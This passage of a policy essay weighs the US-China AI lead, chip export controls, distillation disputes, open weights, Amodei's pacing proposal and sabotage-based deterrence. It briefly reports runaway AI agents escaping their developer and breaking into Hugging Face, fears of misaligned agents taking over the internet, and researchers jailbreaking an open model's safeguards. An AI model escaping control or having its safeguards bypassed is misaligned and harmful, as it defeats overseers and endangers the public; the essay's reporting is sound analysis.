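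China has done little of this preparation. Cankaya writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a report on a workshop of about 40 specialists in Berkeley, that essentially no researchers in mainland China work on treaty verification. Fist and colleagues acknowledge that American government involvement might make other countries trust the tools less, but they think speed matters more. That choice may cause delays later, because Chinese engineers would want to take apart and test an American-designed tap themselves before their government let it into a data centre, and they can't start until they have one.

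## Export controls and the size of the lead

The risk to a government of signing any of these agreements depends on how far ahead or behind it is. American officials who support talks with China also want to stay ahead of it, and they rely on export controls to do so. Both the length of the lead and the controls' contribution to it are hard to establish.

### Measuring the lead in months

The usual way to measure the lead is to take a Chinese model's score on a set of tests and find the day when a public American model first reached it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) did this on 3 December for models with published weights. The best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so it was 93 days behind. When Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. The measured gap grows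 by a day every day until somebody publishes the weights of a better model, so it depends partly on the date of measurement.

The method also measures the lead only in hindsight. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the current American leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. We can't tell from the 93-day figure how long a Chinese company will need to reach 368.

Others have used the same idea with different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a general index of ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking skill, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, also covers hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can finish. In the United States, CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields.

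| Source | Test | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | Spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General index | December 2026 | 3 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. In July, people comparing web pages built by different models preferred those by Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, to those by every American rival, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, the same model scored about 39%, while some American models came close to 90%. The British and American institutes then jointly tested its ability to hack, using 41 known flaws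 in Chrome's software, for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports.

The measured lag also depends on whether developers could have seen the test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4–6 months on public ones but 8–10 months on private ones. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly level with American models from early 2026, while CAISI, whose tests included two sets of unpublished questions, placed it closer to the older GPT-5. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and points out that an independent index showed a steady gap where CAISI found a widening one. Private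 questions would probably have produced a longer lag whoever asked them, although an American agency may well like to report an American lead.

Comparing published models can overstate or understate the American lead. Anthropic held Mythos back in the spring, and in June the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models over security concerns, according to Chen (2026), in *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model*. Release dates therefore reflect policy as well as ability, and the best American systems may be months ahead of anything in the table. Chinese laboratories can hold models back too, as Z.AI did while it tested GLM-5.3. I don't think the evidence supports a single number, but most of it is consistent with a lead of three to eight months in general ability.

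Officials and companies give looser estimates. American leaders had taken comfort in a gap of six to twelve months until Kimi K3 appeared, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi thought this was an overreaction and guessed that the gap was six months, adding that more progress now happens in a month than it used to. Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January that a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. Bessent said in September that China could "never get ahead", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

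### Chips and users

The US lead over China looks larger in compute than in models. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power they could identify and China had about 15%. They could identify only a fraction of the world's clusters, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose theirs.

Chip quality widens the gap. American rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and the newer B300 about 54,000, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A company with only H200s therefore needs about 3.4 times as many chips to match the total TPP of one with B300s, as well as more electricity and cabling.

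China does much better on adoption, partly because its open-weight models are often cheap. CAISI found V4 Pro more cost-efficient than a comparable small American model on five of seven benchmarks. The American maker of the coding tool Cursor built its own model on a Chinese one. A country can thus be months behind in the ability of its models and still have more developers depending on them. That lead in adoption would count for more if the competition is a marathon to spread AI through the economy, as RAND describes it.

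### The controls as they stand

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment, including some that foreign factories make with American technology, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China the extreme ultraviolet machines that other chipmakers use for their most advanced products. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has to use older machines, which require more steps and produce more defective chips.

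The limits on chips have loosened somewhat. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. In January the Commerce Department began considering licences case by case. Chinese demand was weak, mainly because Beijing didn't want its companies to depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. Chinese customs officials told shipping agents in January that H200s were not permitted, and Nvidia told investors in February that it had yet to earn anything from the licences.

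Chinese companies could also rent newer chips in other countries, which was a better option. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, as one of the largest cloud customers of Oracle and Google. He said Malaysia alone was adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity within a few years. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that would power about two million H100s, although much of the capacity was for other customers and work.

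The Commerce Department restricted this practice on 16 November 2026, when it filed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will give companies based in China, or in 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, more than 12 million TPP. That limit is equivalent to 758 H100s, according to National Law Review. Using the earlier figures for an H100, those chips would perform about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations in 90 days, a fortieth of a run at California's threshold. A Chinese company could still train a model like DeepSeek-V3 on them in about four months, but not a frontier model. Renting a little from each of many connected data centres wouldn't avoid the limit, because the rule counts their computing power together.

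An exporter must also check its customer's customers, including who owns them. If a data centre won't provide the information, the government will presume that the exporter knew. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts American-owned buyers that meet reporting conditions. It makes producing advanced chips harder for foreign factories when the US government hasn't approved the designer. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule removed an unenforced Biden-era control on exporting the weights of closed models.

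The rule has gaps. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent computing there. It also exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. The same chips can train a language model, and an exporter would have trouble telling the two uses apart, for the same reasons that data centres are hard to inspect.

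Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department used to advise companies that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and that it supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the power the act would give it. The department now says that a 2023 rule already banned some of this renting. Two other bills would further tighten controls on chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to report their location, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block chip sales to China as it can already block arms sales. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January, when its term ends, will have to be reintroduced.

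The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual. Treasury Secretary Bessent is also the chief American negotiator in the AI dialogue. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

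### From chips to capability

Chips matter at several stages of AI development. A company with more of them can run more experiments to find out which methods work, then train a larger model on more data. After this first training stage, it can have the model attempt millions of problems and learn from its successes. The company also needs chips to serve customers, and it can use the revenue to buy more chips.

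A rough formula connects compute to months. Suppose American developers have $k$ times as much compute as Chinese ones, and both multiply theirs by $g$ each year. Suppose too that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, the estimate behind the draft treaty's figures. Chinese developers then reach each level

$$L = 12 \cdot \frac{\ln k}{\ln 3g}\ \text{months}$$

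after American ones. If compute grows fourfold a year, the five-to-one ratio gives about eight months, which happens to be CAISI's figure. Each further doubling of the American advantage adds only a little over three months.

Controls that slow China's growth matter more than this suggests. If Chinese compute only doubled each year from now on while American compute quadrupled, the lag would be about 11 months for today's best models and 15 months for those released a year from now. On the other hand, the formula wrongly assumes that neither side learns from the other's models. It also treats all of a country's chips as if they belonged to one laboratory.

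### Whether the controls work

The best evidence that the controls have some effect is that Chinese companies try to get around them. They rent chips in Malaysia and pay smugglers' prices, which they would hardly do if they could buy enough at home. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it launched Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. The Moonshot case is weaker evidence than it seems, since a sudden surge in demand would strain an American company too.

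China's own chip production has not filled the gap. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Huawei's main chip at the time was about four fifths as fast as an H100. The company planned a large increase for 2026, but SMIC's older machines limit the quality and number of chips it can make. Huawei also had help from abroad. In 2024 TSMC cut off a Chinese design firm after a chip matching one it had made for the firm turned up in a Huawei AI processor. The new rule on foreign factories addresses this kind of case.

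Smuggling reduces the effect of export controls, though nobody knows by how much. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If one company had all 140,000, it could do four training runs of $10^{26}$ operations at once. Enforcement depends heavily on the countries the chips pass through. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

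Critics of the controls point out that Chinese models are months rather than years behind, four years after the controls began. The chip shortage has also given Chinese engineers a reason to economise, and DeepSeek became known for getting more out of fewer and weaker chips. But American developers can use DeepSeek's published methods on larger clusters, so efficiency gains make catching up easier without necessarily closing the gap.

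Nobody can observe what would have happened without controls. The leaks also make the comparison harder, because a small effect from controls that allowed large-scale renting is weak evidence about controls that prevent it. The new rule could provide a better test. If it holds up in court and Chinese laboratories stay the same distance behind through 2027, it will be hard to argue that foreign compute mattered much to them.

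Most of the loudest participants in the debate have money at stake. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had halved the company's share of the Chinese market and pushed China to develop its own chips. Nvidia would gain billions of dollars if they were lifted. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA, he resigned days before the new rule appeared, amid a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer.

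Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants tighter controls, compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. His company competes with the Chinese laboratories that would get fewer chips. American cloud companies may also gain customers from the new rule, because it exempts their data centres in the five licensed countries. thezvi objects to the argument that good Chinese models prove the controls useless. He thinks that if China already has strong models, selling it the compute to run them and build better ones would be reckless.

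Chinese officials describe the controls as an attempt to monopolise computing power and suppress competition. Huawei benefits from them in part, because they keep its strongest competitor's best products out of the Chinese market.

### The dispute over distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This lets a company with few chips benefit from a training run that somebody else paid for, and export controls on hardware cannot prevent it.

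On 8 September, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies assess that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, and allegedly got past regional blocks by sending requests through grey-market proxies called "transfer stations". According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also dispute DeepSeek's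 figure of $5.6 million for training a model, which they say leaves out the value of the data the company took.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusation had no basis in evidence or law. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and said that American developers had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

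The ministry is right about the technique, but the dispute is mostly about permission. Chinese developers that publish their weights generally invite others to build on them, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. A company that uses a proxy to hide its location presumably knows about the ban. However, breaking a supplier's terms is usually a civil matter, so the ministry has some grounds to complain that security agencies were defending private business.

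It is less clear how much distillation explains. The agencies call it the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Five billion tokens would be only one part in 4,000 of a training set of 20 trillion, but late in training a small number of good worked solutions can still teach a model a lot about reasoning. thezvi thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3's success but accounts for nowhere near all of it. thezvi also thinks Moonshot is closer to the frontier in this late stage than in basic training, which takes the most compute. The uneven results on web pages and hard exploits fit that account.

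Distillation alone will not take a company past the model it copies, but a company can start from a distilled model and improve it with its own training. Bessent's remark that China can never get ahead by distilling is therefore only partly right.

The agencies recommend that American developers respond by checking identities, watching for accounts that are active around the clock, and giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. An honest customer mistaken for a distiller would also get worse answers.

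### What open weights do to the lead

When Moonshot or Z.AI publishes a model, its abilities are no longer exclusive to China. An American start-up, a hospital in Kenya and a criminal gang can all have them the same day. Moonshot's shortage of chips also matters less, because other companies can run its model, Kimi, on their own chips, including American ones that Moonshot couldn't legally buy.

The lead then gives defenders a period of warning, which was about five months in the case of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April. It could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. By September, GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

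Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. Defenders also use open-weight models. Hugging Face relied on them when it fought off OpenAI's runaway agents in July.

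Governments cannot recall a model once its weights are published. If Washington and Beijing agreed now to keep models with GLM-5.3's hacking ability away from criminals, they would be at least two and a half months late. They could only set rules for later releases, and those rules would have to cover American developers too. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, and Raschka puts it only about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer and decided against it. American negotiators would find it awkward to ask Beijing for a restriction that their own government had just rejected.

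## Whether agreements can coexist with keeping a lead

Scott Bessent negotiates with China about AI and also helped to direct the latest controls on China's access to chips. He considers the two compatible because he thinks the United States can hold such talks only while it is ahead. In two essays in June and September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued more fully for doing both. Chinese state newspapers attacked his plan as an attempt to hold their country back, while some Western critics thought it would help China catch up.

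### Amodei's argument

His case comes down to six premises:

1. Advanced AI will become the main source of military and economic power, so a Chinese lead would endanger democracies.
2. AI is improving faster than researchers can make it safe, so developers must slow down.
3. If only the democracies slow down, they can afford to lose no more time than their lead, or China will overtake them.
4. A longer slowdown therefore needs China's agreement.
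5. Controls on chips, distillation and theft widen the lead.
6. A wider lead gives democracies more time to be careful and a stronger position in negotiations.

He concludes that Washington should tighten the controls and negotiate at the same time. In November Amodei again asked Washington to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

The first premise comes mainly from the June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign ten million each to military strategy, making drones and intelligence. He thinks a country three years behind could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make dictatorships permanent.

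*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of this premise vague. One country can have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and drones. Bauschard argues that a lead matters when it creates a specific gap, such as the ability to launch cyberattacks that the other side can't detect or recover from. The estimates of the current lead are in months, not the three years in Amodei's comparison. A few months would matter as much as three years only if AI began improving itself so fast that those months brought progress that now takes years. Amodei thinks this has started to happen, so his first premise depends partly on his second.

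In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei explains that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks that a group of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also expects Chinese developers to run risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, calls that description of American companies untrue. Amodei's essay gives Shultz some support, since in it he urges every leading company to act as if it had caused the Hugging Face break-in. The evidence that Chinese safeguards are weaker than American ones is stronger than the evidence that American safeguards are good enough.

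Chinese executives have largely agreed with Amodei on the fifth premise. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, then a vice-president at Tencent's cloud business, who said in May 2025 that tighter controls would widen the gap in AI adoption in the short term. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. But new controls might take a year or more to lengthen the lead much, because they don't remove the chips that Chinese companies already have, and the dangers that worry Amodei could arrive sooner.

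Amodei wants to keep the lead "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. The June essay also proposes that democracies use a strong position to form a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking machines and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards.

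Amodei's September essay lists possible agreements with China in order of ambition. In The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Aditya Sinha describes four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on the SALT missile talks. Sinha objects that satellites could count missiles but can't measure a rate of self-improvement. Amodei considers a full pause unlikely, but he told CBS News that the US and China could probably agree to ban the use of AI for bioterrorism.

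### How much time a lead buys

Suppose China is $L$ months behind, the United States slows to a fraction $s$ of its full speed, and China carries on at full speed. The lead then shrinks by $1-s$ months every month, so it lasts

$$\frac{L}{1-s}\ \text{months}$$

| Lead | American speed | China draws level after | American progress lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Three quarters | 24 months | 6 months |
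| 6 months | Half | 12 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | Half | 6 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | Full halt | 3 months | 3 months |

The delay in the last column always equals the lead. A gentle slowdown can last longer than a sharp one, but both will have delayed American AI by the same amount when China draws level. Estimates of the lead range from about three to eight months, so the United States could delay dangerous models by about that long without falling behind. Amodei wants an extra year or two, which is longer than any of these estimates, so he needs China's agreement if his other premises are right.

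The range is also a practical problem. If officials assumed a lead of eight months when it was really three, and slowed development by the full eight, China would end up five months ahead.

*America First* argues that the United States could perhaps pace AI without China's agreement, because only one country can produce a frontier model. The calculation above assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, they would slow down when American companies did. Suppose they fell to three quarters of full speed when American companies fell to half. A six-month lead would then last 24 months instead of 12, and American AI would arrive a year later than it would have at full speed. Nobody knows how large this effect is, and it would probably shrink as Chinese companies learned to do more themselves.

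The same formula applies if China secretly breaks an agreement. If both countries are moving at half speed and China returns to full speed, it erases a six-month lead in 12 months. If both have halted completely and the lead is three months, China erases it in three months. The lead protects the United States if American officials discover the breach and American companies get back to full speed before then. If detection and the return to full speed take six months together, the United States keeps three months of its lead in the half-speed case but ends up three months behind in the full halt.

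China has no such margin. If American companies cheat for six months in the half-speed case, the gap grows from six months to nine. Suppose that a lead of 12 months would be decisive for either country. An American breakout would then succeed after

$$\frac{12-L}{1-s}\ \text{months}$$

and a Chinese one after

$$\frac{12+L}{1-s}\ \text{months}$$

because China would first have to catch up. With a lead of six months and both at half speed, Beijing has 12 months to discover American cheating, while Washington has 36 months to discover Chinese cheating. If export controls widen the lead to nine months before the agreement begins, Beijing has only six months and Washington has 42.

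The figure of 12 months is invented, and perhaps no lead would be decisive. But if leaders believe that some lead would be, the sixth premise implies that a wider lead makes signing safer for the United States and more dangerous for China. Beijing would therefore need stronger guarantees, such as better access to American laboratories than it gives to its own, and Washington has shown no interest in offering that.

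### The Chinese replies

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, the state-backed newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. HK01's fuller summary, *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展* ("Anthropic calls for slowing AI development"), says Global Times read Amodei as proposing that the United States first choke off China's supplies to widen the gap, and only then negotiate, with conditions, about slowing down together. Global Times considers it impossible to contain China and discuss global AI safety at the same time.

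China Daily, the government's main English-language newspaper, compared the plan to a club that drafted its rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. China Daily added that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". Lizzi Lee, who studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, has asked what cooperation means if one side denies the other chips.

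Lee's question has an easy answer for some dangers. China doesn't need American chips to report a runaway model or to keep terrorists from getting help with a pathogen. The answer is harder for a slowdown, which would further hold back Chinese companies that the controls already restrict. The only condition Amodei proposes for ending the controls is that China join the coalition, and he gives no date. A Chinese official could fairly read this as a request to help make second place permanent. Trump encouraged that reading on 14 September, when he said that the United States was leading and that he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins".

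Cold War history doesn't reassure everyone in Beijing, though Americans often cite it as encouragement. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works on AI policy, reminded a Chinese counterpart there that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied, according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026).

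However, China Daily weakened its case by arguing that American controls had failed, citing the success of DeepSeek and Kimi K3. If the controls had failed, they would be a poor reason to refuse a deal. The newspaper also wanted the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", which is close to Bessent's position.

The attacks did not stop the talks. Eleven days after the Global Times editorial, Xi visited the White House and the two governments agreed on their incident channel. The latest American chip rule took effect the day Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. Export controls and modest safety cooperation have therefore already coexisted, though neither government has yet given up anything it wanted to build.

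Distrust among Chinese engineers could be harder to deal with. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a viral post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who fears that a few companies will keep the best AI for a small minority. He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Liu works at DeepSeek partly to prevent an Anthropic monopoly, much as Amodei builds AI partly to prevent a Chinese lead, so each treats the other's progress as a reason not to stop. Readers' comments were overwhelmingly supportive of Liu. Engineers like him would have to carry out an agreement and report violations, and they may do neither if they think it is meant to protect American companies.

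In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci argues that Amodei's language also makes cooperation harder for democracies. He cites research which found that describing an adversary negatively makes the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. He acknowledges that the research concerned the public rather than leaders. He recommends emphasising what both countries stand to lose.

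### Critics who fear the race and critics who fear a deal

Some people think trying to stay far ahead is the main danger. Bauschard cites FP Analytics, which warned in a March 2025 report that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. He argues that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. If this is right, the sixth premise could be badly wrong, because widening the lead might provoke a conflict before anyone had used the extra time for safety work.

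Sinha makes a related point using a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, one country leads another, and the outcome depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether there is anything to win. In one outcome, called "Subversion", the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it. Sinha thinks Amodei's plan assumes this outcome. In the model, Subversion ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, not when its supply of chips falls.

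That suggests Washington could gain more from sharing evidence of danger with Beijing than from tightening controls. Sinha counts three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing incident data. But the model describes what the follower wants to do and doesn't account for how controls affect what it can do. Sinha is more persuasive in objecting to talk of an almost unlimited prize, such as Trump's remark or Bessent's claim that under a Chinese lead "nothing else would matter". As in the earlier payoff example, such beliefs make agreement harder, and Amodei's image of the swordsmen also encourages them.

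Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, objects that Amodei would regulate AI at the wrong stage. The June essay proposes mandatory tests and letting the government block a model's release, while Amadori thinks only worldwide limits on developing powerful AI could prevent catastrophe. The September essay partly moves towards this by including limits on pace. But democracies would still slow down only as far as their lead allows, while controls hold China back, and ControlAI would presumably see this as a slower race.

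*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), by contrast, sides with Trump. The order of Amodei's three steps gives this complaint some force. American companies would let evaluators in first, democracies would limit their pace next, and China would have to act only in the last step, which Amodei admits may not be achievable. China could wait through the first two steps, and by then Washington might have laws, agencies and industry agreements that it couldn't undo quickly. American companies might therefore need longer to speed up again than the breakout calculation allows.

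Officials and commentators who want no slowdown at all give further reasons. David Feith, a former Trump administration official, told a Senate committee in June that the United States must win the race and that export controls were important for preserving its advantages (Feith (2026)). The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) warns that a multinational body could import foreign limits on what AI systems may say. Negotiators could avoid that by keeping speech out of the agreement, and none of Amodei's four levels seems to require including it. Feith's position is harder to answer, because slowing down is a waste if winning is both possible and safe. But winning gives no protection against an American model that escapes from its own developers, as OpenAI's did in July.

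### Controls as a bargaining chip

Bessent's claim that a lead makes talks possible doesn't specify what the lead should be used to achieve. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026), a Lawfare article, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein start from the premise that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States be ready to throttle China's AI progress and use that threat to get both countries to slow down.

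This differs from Amodei's plan, which would keep export controls in place. Suppose the controls leave China 2 points worse off whether or not it signs an agreement. They then give it no reason to sign. If they leave it 2 points worse off only when it refuses, signing becomes 2 points more attractive. Controls therefore work as leverage only if Washington is willing to lift them, or at least to refrain from tightening them, in return for something. Under Amodei's plan, they protect the lead but don't do much to persuade Beijing.

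Salib's and Amodei's positions also call for different outcomes. If China won't accept permanent second place, an agreement has to let it catch up eventually, for example under an equal limit on training. In two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic treats a commanding lead for democracies as the good outcome and a China competitive near the frontier as the bad one. There may be no deal that satisfies both Salib's condition and Anthropic's preference. An American government would have to decide whether its goal is to prevent a Chinese lead or to prevent equality, and only the first goal leaves much room for bargaining.

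China can also retaliate against throttling. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* describes China as less dependent on the American market than it used to be, and as having held back shipments of critical minerals and magnets to put pressure on Washington. In October 2025 Beijing announced broad controls on rare earths, Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100%, and within weeks both had backed down. The threats did produce an agreement, but it was a temporary truce that restored some of the trade each side had disrupted. A pacing agreement would have to last for years and would require new sacrifices from both countries.

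Each side would also doubt the other's promises. A later president or Congress could restore any control Trump lifted, and American officials couldn't recover chips once they were sold.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Another way to protect the weaker side is to let it threaten the stronger side's data centres. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, described this in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

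If one country seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start by having spies secretly spoil a training run, then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Because each government would expect this, none would openly try to dominate. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that AI powers are already in roughly this position, since large data centres are easy to damage. To make the situation more stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and allow some mutual monitoring. They also want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and to make more chips and drones in the United States.

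This could give China a safeguard that a written agreement lacks, because it wouldn't have to trust an American promise to go slowly if it could interrupt an American breakout. For the United States, the theory reverses the sixth premise, because a wider American lead would bring China closer to having a reason to attack.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted the nuclear analogy soon after the proposal appeared. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas MAIM requires a government to strike first, based on a guess about how far a rival's research has progressed. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has argued that such progress is too hard to observe. Intelligence agencies could miss a breakthrough in algorithms, or mistake ordinary commercial work for a bid for dominance. Sabotage might also delay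 the target only briefly if it had copied its models elsewhere.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. That is true, and governments have lived with vague nuclear threats for decades. But they rarely had to decide every few months whether an opponent's latest product justified bombing. The Hugging Face break-in also shows why countries that relied on MAIM would need an incident channel more than countries that didn't. A government that expected sabotage would be even more likely to mistake an escaped model for an attack.

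MAIM and inspections could support each other, since a government that can check a rival's data centres has less reason to attack them. MAIM looks too dangerous to choose deliberately as a substitute for inspections, although some of it may happen anyway.

### Four possible bargains

The proposals for combining cooperation with competition offer China quite different things.

| Bargain | What the United States offers | What it wants from China | Main difficulty |
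|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic coalition open to others | Chips and other benefits for members | Common standards and an end to AI-powered repression | The Communist Party would have to change how it rules |
| Shared benefits | Medicines, research and perhaps access to models | Acceptance of limits | Shared models can also have military uses |
| Narrow safety deals | Information and equal restraint | The same | They don't slow development |
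| Controls for verified limits | More chips or computing access | Limits on training, with inspections | Each side fears that the other will keep its gains and leave |

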